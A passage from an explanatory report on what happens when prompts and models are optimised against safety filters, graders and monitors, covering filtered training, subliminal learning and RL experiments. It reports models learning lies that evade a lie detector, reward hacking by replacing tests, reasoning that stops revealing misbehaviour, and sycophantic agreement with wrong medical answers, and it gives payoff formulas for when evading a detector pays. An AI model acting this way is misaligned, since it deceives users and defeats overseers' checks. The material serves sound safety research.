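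The team also had a language model edit the exploit out of the finished prompts. The score that GEPA had been optimising fell, as expected when a prompt stops exploiting the scoring, while the measure of true quality rose. In the word puzzle, editing cut the rate of exploitation from 47% to 25% and raised true quality from 0.39 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a deployer, the equivalent of the lower score would be a higher block rate, which could look like a loss of safety to anyone who saw only that number.

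To do this well, the editor sometimes had to be told what to look for. When Biddulph and Carroll gave it only a general definition of exploiting a score, the rate in the word puzzle fell only to 43%. The editor didn't identify an instruction to leave out criticism as an exploit, because it hadn't been told that users would ask for criticism. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

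### What a reader of the prompt can catch

Someone who reads a prompt sees instructions that will affect every reply, including replies to questions nobody thought to test. Several of the faults in these studies were visible in the prompts themselves. Anyone who opened Wahi's winning judge prompt could see that the rubric was missing, and the preamble full of standard terms would have looked odd to a contract lawyer. One change that the Intel gate accepted began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", although no real user would be running a benchmark. A later one told the model not to refuse automation requests over concerns about spam or reputational harm. Khan and colleagues say they wouldn't release it without human review.

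Automatic checks missed some of what a person could see. The Intel check for dangerous phrases stopped four proposals but let both of these clauses through. In Wahi's system, a language model reviewed every change before it took effect, and six of the changes it approved then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Long prompts are also tiring to read, but Biddulph and Carroll could often cut theirs to less than half the length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the exploit was explicit just as often in the shorter versions.

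Reading a prompt helps least when an instruction causes harm indirectly. In the task about delusional ideas, one prompt only told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Reading can also miss a fault that the model already has, because the prompt does not need to mention it. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts did not need to discourage criticism.

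The pharmacy's chatbot has both problems. It was giving the wrong dose before the revision, and an instruction to sound warmer and more tentative would look harmless to almost any reader. Someone who knows the right dose would have to read the replies to catch the error.

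## Experiments on training with data that passed a filter

Researchers have to test a model's outputs to find out what it learned from filtered data, because they can't read the changes that fine-tuning makes to its weights as they could read a revised prompt.

In these experiments, as in the two-round example, a model usually trains only on examples that pass a filter. These may be the model's own outputs or text that people wrote, such as web pages and forum posts. Experiments since 2020 show that filtering makes models less toxic, according to both classifiers and human raters. But a classifier's mistakes affect the training data as much as its correct classifications do, and some traits get through the filter even when the classifier makes no mistakes.

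### Building the filter into a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a team at Facebook tried several versions of the method on chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. In one test, the team removed every exchange in which a classifier flagged either the reply or the message before it, which left 70% of the data. An older classifier then flagged 5.8% of the new model's replies to Reddit messages, compared with 15.9% for a model trained on all the data. The team also tried removing all posts by people who often wrote offensive ones. This discarded far more data but lowered the figure only to 11.1%, probably because it kept the occasional offensive posts by everyone else.

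A chatbot trained on data without insults may respond poorly to one, for example by repeating it. So the team also tried keeping the flagged exchanges and replacing each reply with a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They called this "baking in" the filter because the finished chatbot was meant to work without one.

| | Replies to Reddit messages that a classifier flagged | Replies to Reddit messages that changed the subject | Replies to provocation that people rated acceptable |
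|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 10.0% | – | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the replaced replies | 0.9% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained from scratch on the replaced replies | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.3% |
| Original chatbot with a filter | – | – | 87.2% |

By the classifier's measure, training from scratch removed nearly all the harm. But this chatbot did little except change the subject when responding to Reddit messages, though not in ordinary friendly conversation. The human ratings come from 180 other conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure what the classifier missed. The difference between 75.6% and 68.3% is only 13 conversations and may be due to chance. The ratings show that the chatbot with almost no flagged replies still gave many bad ones under provocation, and that keeping the filter in place worked better than training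 on its classifications.

Xu, Ju and colleagues recognised that grading a system with its own filter would make it "appear to be perfect", so they used only human ratings for systems that included the filter. Their safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of messages in conversations about politics, religion, drugs, sex and medical advice. Most of those messages were probably harmless, so this isn't a miss rate. But the classifier had learned to recognise abuse, not bad advice, so a pharmacy's chatbot trained on its labels would have learned very little about wrong doses.

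Google combined filtered training with a filter on the finished product in *LaMDA* (2022). Crowdworkers labelled replies for safety and quality, and the model learned to predict their labels. The developers used these predictions to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000, fine-tuned the model on what was left, and discarded unsafe candidate replies before users saw them. Other crowdworkers judged the replies much safer, though still well short of replies that people wrote. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the filter. The crowdworkers who wrote the test conversations also tended to find common problems, so they could easily have missed a rare blind spot.

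Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a variation called context distillation. The developers told the model to be safe and responsible, collected its replies, and trained it to give the same replies without the instruction. They used a reward model that scored safety to select the examples for this training, so the scores determined where the model learned the more cautious reply.

Training data collected from a live product has already been through the product's filter. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), a paper about one chatbot, points out that any unsafe reply in such data is one the chatbot's classifier failed to catch. The developers first updated the classifier using human labels on the live conversations, then used it to pick out examples for training.

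### A test with human raters

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind paper by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, provides the clearest early evidence on whether filtering reduces harm or only lowers toxicity scores. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages, then trained others on filtered versions of the same pages. Their filter was Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

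The team removed pages scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of many sentence openings, and Perspective scored the continuations. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations of an opening scored above 0.5.

| Training pages | Share of pages kept | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
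| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| All, with an output filter | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Scores up to 0.05, with an output filter | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

To filter outputs, the system generated up to four continuations, stopped if one scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier, and otherwise returned the one with the lowest score. The team used a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't be used both to select outputs and to grade them. For the training pages, however, they chose Perspective because it was closest to the measure they would use for grading.

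Even the strictest training filter worked less well than an output filter on the model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth or so of the pages still produced something toxic for 41% of toxic openings. Clean training data didn't guarantee clean outputs for the image generators in *No Safe Dose* either.

The team then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. Their average toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in line with Perspective's scores. Since the raters played no part in the filtering, this is good evidence that much of the improvement was real.

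As the filtering became stronger, the raters agreed less often with Perspective about the continuations that still scored above 0.75. After the strongest filtering, most of these continuations were false alarms, as the arithmetic of repeated selection predicts. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues therefore doubted that lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic.

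The study is much less informative about toxic text that Perspective scored as harmless. A random sample would have contained very few high scores, so the team showed the raters more of them, then reweighted the results to get fair averages. That was a sensible way to study false alarms, but it leaves less evidence about the low scores. If raters read 100 low-scoring continuations and found nothing toxic, the true rate among such continuations could still be about 3%. At that rate, if 99% of all continuations score low, the filter could be missing more toxic text than it flags, even if every flag is correct.

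### What else disappears

Filtering also affects how well a model handles harmless text. Researchers measure this by the model's loss on a text of *n* tokens:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each token)

With the strictest filter, DeepMind's model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Raters noticed little difference in grammar or clarity. But a toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal activations was less accurate than one built on the original model's, with an F1 score of 73 instead of 78. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore be slightly worse at recognising it.

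Filtering worsened predictions more for text about some groups than others. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the text about women. Among the ethnic groups compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

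Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with an older model, GPT-2, and several ways of making it less toxic. One was to fine-tune it on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Others used a classifier or a second model to steer its choice of each word. The team measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model has a perplexity of 20, its predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

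One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and another method's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Some of the increase probably arose because the methods learned from online comments and were tested on tweets, but that wouldn't explain why it was so much larger for some groups. Crowdworkers who compared continuations also found that the detoxified models stayed on topic less well when the opening was in African-American English.

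The team traces this to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat both the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, and a model trained on what passes learns to avoid them. If a model stops writing about gay people, its scores improve without its outputs becoming less harmful. By the definitions used here, that part of the improvement is gaming, and in this case it makes the model worse for users.

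The scores can also mislead about which groups get toxic replies. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as openings, Perspective rated continuations of African-American English as toxic more often than continuations of white-aligned English, both before filtering (72% against 59%) and after the strictest filtering (22% against 14%). Human raters saw no clear difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity scores for the two groups were 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. Each average covers 100 continuations, so differences this small could easily be chance, but the ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

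Loss can hide serious damage as well. Suppose an output filter lets through only one in ten of the texts that mention women. Each of these texts becomes at most ten times less likely. In general, if the filter passes every text with a probability of at least ε, then

increase in loss ≤ −(ln ε)/*n*

For a text of 100 tokens and an ε of 0.1, the loss increases by at most 0.023, whereas the strictest training filter raised the loss on the least toxic pages by 0.17. A product could nearly stop mentioning women with almost no change in loss, so a deployer would also need to count what the product writes about.

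### Perspective as both filter and yardstick

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data for language models in 29 of the papers and to evaluate models in 61. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training text with it. The review describes a loop in which researchers trained models on labels from Perspective and then used Perspective to grade the models. A model that inherits Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test, because the test contains the same mistakes.

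The argument is sound, but the review doesn't measure how much the loop inflated anyone's results. DeepMind's study used Perspective both to filter and to grade, but its human raters still exposed the false alarms, which shows that the loop can be broken. The risk is greatest for studies that reported only the automatic scores. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may also look worse than other filters partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

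Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote a benchmark called SASS to show what Perspective misses. It has 250 short texts, most of them examples of politely worded prejudice, manipulation or harassment. Perspective caught only 5% of the texts that the researchers considered toxic. A blackmailer's offer to keep a secret in return for obedience scored 12%, low enough to pass the mildest of DeepMind's training filters. An enthusiastic remark about how "freaking crazy" it was that someone had surfed a huge wave scored 67%.

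The 5% isn't a good estimate of Perspective's usual recall, because the researchers wrote 15 texts in each category while checking them against Perspective, and the other 10 using what they had learned. They also supplied the human toxicity scores themselves. On SASS, Perspective's F1 score was 8, against 61 for GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. On 1,000 tweets from an ordinary hate speech benchmark, the scores were 48 and 52. SASS shows that Perspective missed some polite abuse, but it doesn't measure how often a filtered model would write it.

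Perspective also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a popular set of prompts that Perspective had first scored by 2020. The number of prompts Perspective rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on a public leaderboard that had existed for only about six months. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place without any change to its outputs.

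Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but warned that it couldn't announce every one. Anyone who scored a new model and compared the results with an older model's published scores could therefore have mistaken an update to Perspective for progress. Deployers face the same problem when a provider updates a filter automatically, as AWS does. The block rate can then fall even though the generator hasn't changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts, because a change in those scores shows that the filter has changed.

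This kind of checking will soon be impossible for Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, because demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw isn't offering help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with it on those texts. But nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's outputs or repeat an old experiment from the beginning.

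### Traits that survive an accurate filter

The problems described so far arise because the filter misjudges some texts. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from its training data even though every example is harmless and the filter judges each one correctly. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when it happens.

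The experiment starts with a model, the teacher, whose system prompt tells it that it loves an animal, such as wolves. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the prompt about wolves. The researchers then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. In one version, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after it.

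The procedure resembles the context distillation in *Llama 2*, but Meta wanted the model to learn the instruction. Here, the student learns a preference unrelated to the task.

A filter can't stop this by reading each example, because the trait is in the frequencies and not in any one list. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the teacher writes the list *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the same model writes it without the prompt about wolves. The filter passes *x* with some probability *a*(*x*), which depends only on the text. Among the lists that pass, the ratio of the two models' frequencies is

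*p*(*x*)*a*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)*a*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

apart from a constant that is the same for every list. The filter's decision cancels out, so whatever made the teacher's lists different before filtering still makes them different afterwards.

Suppose the teacher writes a 7 in a certain position 11% of the time and an ordinary model does so 10% of the time. A single 7 is almost no evidence of which model wrote it. Over 10,000 lists, however, the difference is more than three times the standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so training can pick it up. It is less clear why learning to write slightly more 7s should make a model fond of wolves. One hypothesis is that the same weights affect both, so changing one also changes the other. Consistent with this, earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite found that the effect disappears if training skips the digits on which the teacher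 and the ordinary model would disagree.

The effect is fragile. It depends on a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's original weight matrices *W*<sub>0</sub> unchanged and adds a correction to it:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and *r* is the correction's rank, which limits how complicated it can be. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for wolves was strongest at intermediate ranks.

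| Rank of the correction | Answers containing "wolf" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When the team trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt was changed or removed between training and the test. At rank 32, removing the prompt cut the share of "wolf" answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. Some animals didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, didn't show the effect. Cloud and colleagues had found it more consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

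Deployers often meet the conditions that favour the effect. Many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA, and a product may well keep the same system prompt in training and in use. But a favourite animal is very different from a harmful trait, and a student that says it loves wolves would be caught by a filter for mentions of wolves. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason not to rely on screening the training data, but it doesn't show that the finished model's harmful outputs would get past an output filter.

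An accurate filter can also let through a more ordinary kind of trait. Suppose the pharmacy's developer tells a large model always to name a definite dose, collects its replies, and has a pharmacist delete every one with a wrong dose. The developer then trains a smaller model on the remaining replies. Along with the doses, the smaller model may learn to always name one, even for medicines it knows little about. Checking the training data again wouldn't reveal the problem, because every dose in it is right. To find it, the developer would have to ask the smaller model about medicines that aren't in the training data.

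## Experiments in which a detector shapes the reward

A filter on the training data can only sort examples that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs throughout training and learns from the scores a grader gives them. If the grader is a filter, the model may produce outputs that the filter misjudges in ways no example in the original data would have revealed.

Some experiments of this kind produced models that got false answers past the detector almost every time, while others produced models that human reviewers judged safer. The outcome seems to depend mainly on how much reward an undetected bad output gets compared with the best good one, and on whether the detector's misses follow a pattern the model can learn.

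### Learning from attempts and learning from pairs

Training is on-policy when the model learns from outputs it has just written, and off-policy when it learns from outputs that someone collected beforehand.

GRPO, a common on-policy method, has the model write several replies to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes eight false replies. A detector catches seven, which score −1, and misses one, which scores 2. The average is −0.625. GRPO divides each reply's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, so the missed reply gets a weight of +2.6 in the update and each caught reply gets −0.4. If the kind of reply the detector misses initially made up one in 1,000 outputs, and each stage of training doubled its odds, it would make up about half of outputs after ten stages.

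According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers dropped prompts for which eight sample replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same score.

DPO, an off-policy method, uses fixed pairs of replies in which a labeller has marked one as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other. It doesn't score new replies from the model, so the model can pick up a filter's mistakes only from the pairs.

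Both methods usually hold the model close to where it started. In GRPO, training maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets how strongly the penalty counts.

### A lie detector that helps to label the data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested both methods on a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Deceptive answers contradict information in the model's instructions. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that it happened.

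The detector was a simple classifier that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and then used it to help label most of the rest. They simulated cheap labellers, who preferred lies they didn't notice, and expensive labellers, who recognised any lie and strongly disliked it. Answers flagged by the detector went to the expensive labellers. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. With these values, the labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time.

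Developers might want such a system because it reduces the number of expensive labels they need. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, a tenth of the answers are lies and the developer can afford to check 15% of all answers. If the developer picks those answers at random, the average reward for a lie is about 1.5, which is higher than the reward for the truth. It falls to −0.4 if a detector with 80% recall picks them.

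GRPO used scores from a separate reward model, which was first trained to predict the labellers' choices. The reward model therefore had to learn from the labels which lies the detector missed. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Detector's recall during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
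| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers, often because its instructions said that it was being forced to lie. Two of the three models in the table therefore lied less often than the original.

In the full set of runs, GRPO produced deception rates above 85% once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as recall fell and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall. The detector used in training missed nearly all of the deceptive GRPO models' lies, so anyone who counted only its flags would have thought these models honest.

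Nearly all of the lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored much higher than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. These scores partly support Ball and Haupt's argument that tuning a model to pass a filter pushes its outputs towards the filter's threshold.

### Why lying paid

Suppose that a model can't choose which of its lies the detector catches. If the detector's recall is *r*, the average lie earns

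2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying gets a higher average reward only when the detector's recall is below one third. The average reward for a lie is 0.29 at 57% recall and −0.1 at 70%. The GRPO models nevertheless kept lying when recall was about twice the one-third threshold.

They could do so because their lies weren't typical of the dataset. If a particular kind of lie passes with probability *q*, it earns an average of 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, which is more than the truth earns when *q* is above two thirds. With 70% recall, only 30% of the lies in the dataset pass. But if those lies have something in common, a model can learn to tell only that kind, and each one earns close to 2.

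By this argument, lying could be worthwhile at any recall below 100%. High recall seems to have prevented it partly by making examples of undetected lies scarce. Cundy and Gleave labelled 58,500 pairs, which would include about 25,000 undetected lies at 57% recall but only 2,900 at 95%. With fewer examples, the reward model is less likely to learn which lies escape detection. In a variant that learned from the exact rewards, the reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's recall was 70%, and 35% when it was 88%. Over the same range, the trained model's deception rate dropped from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's lower accuracy alone can explain such a large drop. The two-thirds condition may help to explain it, because a small loss of confidence could mean that many kinds of lie stop being worthwhile at once.

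The variant also shows that no single level of recall is safe in every setup. In an appendix, the model switches from lying to honesty at about 60% recall with the ordinary reward model and about 75% with the better-informed one. The 60% figure is lower than the one in the main text. A deployer who uses a filter's verdicts directly as the reward gives the model exact information about what passes, so honesty could require even higher recall.

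If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and KL penalty, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>score/β</sup>, where β is the weight of the penalty. An undetected lie scores 1 more than the truth, so its odds relative to the truth rise by a factor of *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. Suppose the starting model tells one such lie for every 1,000 truths. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the trained model tells about 22 lies for every truth. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and the trained model still lies less than 1% of the time.

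The experiment showed the same tendency. With recall near 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. With recall near 90%, β had much less effect. But a KL penalty only preserves what the starting model already does. It would protect an honest model from learning to lie, but it wouldn't stop the pharmacy's chatbot from giving the wrong dose if the chatbot already did so before training.

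Changing β had no clear effect on DPO. The DPO models seem to have learned roughly how often the labellers preferred lies, but not which lies would pass the detector.

### How far the lie detector result carries

Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their labellers followed a fixed formula. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The exact detector recall at which models switch to lying could easily differ in other settings.

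The experiment also built in an incentive to lie, because an undetected lie received twice as much reward as the truth. Many harmful outputs have no such advantage. If a chatbot's users prefer politeness, an insult won't increase its reward even if the detector misses it. But an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose may well seem more useful than a referral to the pharmacist.

Most output filters also differ from this detector in that nobody reviews what they block. Cundy and Gleave tried making the detector's flag final, so a wrongly flagged truth also earned −1. Between 50% and 90% recall, the results were similar. Above 90%, deception appeared to rise again, but this rests on preliminary runs, and the model lied far more in one of them than in the others. To catch over 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. That lowers the average reward for the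 truth from 1 to 0.8, and the false alarms also give the reward model more information about what the detector responds to. Raising recall by loosening the definition of a suspicious output may therefore stop helping at some point.

### Random and systematic mistakes

If the payoff argument is right, a detector with random errors should be safer to train against than an equally accurate one with a consistent blind spot. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main task, the model wrote code and could get full marks by replacing the tests meant to check its code. A monitor penalised replies it flagged as cheating. The team ran each version ten times.

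Most runs still ended in cheating when the monitor was an ordinary probe or language model. The team then simulated weaker monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

A random 10% error rate is tolerable because honesty still earned more reward than cheating on average. A successful cheat earned 3.5, but a penalty of 3 nine times out of ten reduced the average to 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 if it was correct, which happened about 35% of the time, for an average of about 1.25 after false alarms. But if the model finds a way of cheating that a real monitor always misses, cheating earns the full 3.5.

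A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Four language models were about equally accurate judges on a fixed test, but the more capable ones remained more effective once training began. In a second task, where a model was trained to write biographies, a probe for false claims had a recall of 68% on its own training data but only about 30% on the cheating that emerged during the model's training.

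Light or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavier ones stopped it more often but gave the model more reason to learn how to avoid the monitor. In 40% of the runs with the heaviest graded penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that penalties on a model's visible reasoning improved behaviour under light optimisation but could also lead the model to write reasoning that no longer revealed its misbehaviour.

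Giving the model easier problems reduced cheating. When it could solve about half of them at the start instead of a fifth, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating also became less frequent in the monitored runs. Hochberg's model predicts the direction of this effect, because honest work earns more when the task is solvable.

The third task resembles the pharmacy's chatbot. Patients asked medical questions and suggested answers, half of which were wrong. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it matched a physician's answer and 0.5 if it agreed with the patient's wrong answer. A model that always agreed would earn 0.75 on average. Qwen3-4B initially matched the physician on only about a quarter of the standard training questions. It learned to agree with patients, and penalties from an ordinary probe didn't reduce this.

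The team then lowered the monitor's threshold and used easier questions. They also switched to a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, dropped flagged replies from the training instead of penalising them. Both versions reduced agreement with wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the scoring flaw. A language model measured this by comparing replies with the suggested answers, so the result doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts. These changes required some knowledge of what the model was doing wrong, which a deployer who sees only the block rate wouldn't have.

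### Safety graders that improved independent measures

OpenAI put a safety grader into the reward when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply that clearly breaks the safety policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. A reply that declines part of a request can still score well on helpfulness if it explains why and offers a useful alternative. OpenAI's earlier method taught models either to comply or to refuse.

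The team compared the methods on two otherwise similar models, and compared GPT-5 with the older o3. Outside reviewers read replies to 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity and used their own judgement of what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Replies rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, new reward | 90% | 53% |
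| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was also a third lower with the new reward. Since the reviewers had no part in the training, this is better evidence of real improvement than a drop in the grader's own flags. But the older method also trained models on safety, so the comparison shows that one way of using a safety grader beat another, not that a grader in the reward is better than none. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides the reward. The reviewers were looking for replies that could help someone do harm, so their ratings are weak evidence about confident factual errors, such as a wrong dose.

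The second reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also combines safety with helpfulness. A reply that the filter classifies as unsafe scores at most −10, and a refusal scores at most −5. With its reasoning mode off, the model's share of safe replies rose from 48% before training to 87% after, as rated by a large language model that had no part in the training.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw false claims. They report 58% fewer false claims, but most of the reduction comes from running the probes and inserting corrections while the model is in use. The trained model on its own made 10% fewer false claims. It still made about 63 factual claims per reply, so it hadn't improved by saying less. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web searches, but it had also labelled the probes' training data, so it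 could have passed its mistakes on to the probes.

During training, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could change what it wrote but not how the copy represented that text. Prasad and colleagues think this made it easier for the model to learn to be accurate than to fool the probes, but acknowledge that longer training might change that.

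*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) gives the DPO result some support. Wehner and Fritz had a small Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, used a probe to pick the most and least toxic reply to each comment, and trained the model on these fixed pairs. The model's rate of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe could still tell toxic replies from harmless ones almost perfectly. The test used one training run and 100 prompts, so the drop could be due to chance. The classifier that measured toxicity had also supplied the probe's labels.

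### What separates the two outcomes

The payoff calculation for the lie detector also works for other rewards. Suppose an undetected harmful reply earns *u*, a detected one costs *c*, and the best safe reply the model can produce earns *t*. A harmful reply that passes with probability *q* pays when

*q* > (*t* + *c*) / (*u* + *c*)

Cundy and Gleave's rewards give the two-thirds condition. OpenAI's reward gives zero to a reply that the grader identifies as clearly unsafe, so *c* is 0 and the condition becomes *q* > *t*/*u*.

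Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has no reliable information about a dose. A confident guess would score 0.9 for helpfulness and a bare refusal 0.3. Guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing if the grader misses more than a third of wrong doses. If the grader gives 0.7 to a referral that also explains which details the pharmacist will need, guessing has a higher expected reward than the referral only if the grader misses more than 78% of wrong doses.

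A heavier penalty also means the guess must pass the filter more often to be worth more than a refusal. If a bare refusal still earns 0.3 and the penalty for a detected wrong dose is 10, the guess must pass more than 94% of the time. But a filter that can't check doses might pass a politely worded guess every time, and then no penalty is large enough. The chatbot would then gain from guessing unless an honest reply earned at least as much.

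On-policy training alone doesn't explain why some studies had good results and others had bad ones, since OpenAI, the Qwen team, and Prasad and colleagues all used it and saw improvement. It makes a detector's blind spot easier to find, but the rewards determine whether the model gains by exploiting it. The studies also differ in their models, graders and amounts of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rewards. Wong and colleagues came closer to isolating it by using easier coding problems, which made honest work more rewarding without changing the monitors or penalties. Models then cheated less often, as expected if they exploit blind spots when doing so earns more reward. In the biography task, though, easier subjects slightly worsened the results with a probe.

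## Documented cases of companies optimising for a fixed test

In these experiments, researchers set the rewards themselves and could check the results against a separate measure of harm. When a company tunes its own product, outsiders rarely learn what it changed. In three recent cases, enough became public to compare a company's test results with other evidence: Meta's clean-up of searches for scam ads, China's tests for chatbots, and a version of Meta's Llama 4 model tuned for a leaderboard. In each case, an outside body judged companies by a test they could at least partly anticipate, though none involved a deployer tuning a chatbot to pass a moderation filter.

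### Scam ads in Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for fake investment schemes and false celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (December 31, 2025) draws on internal documents to describe the company's response.

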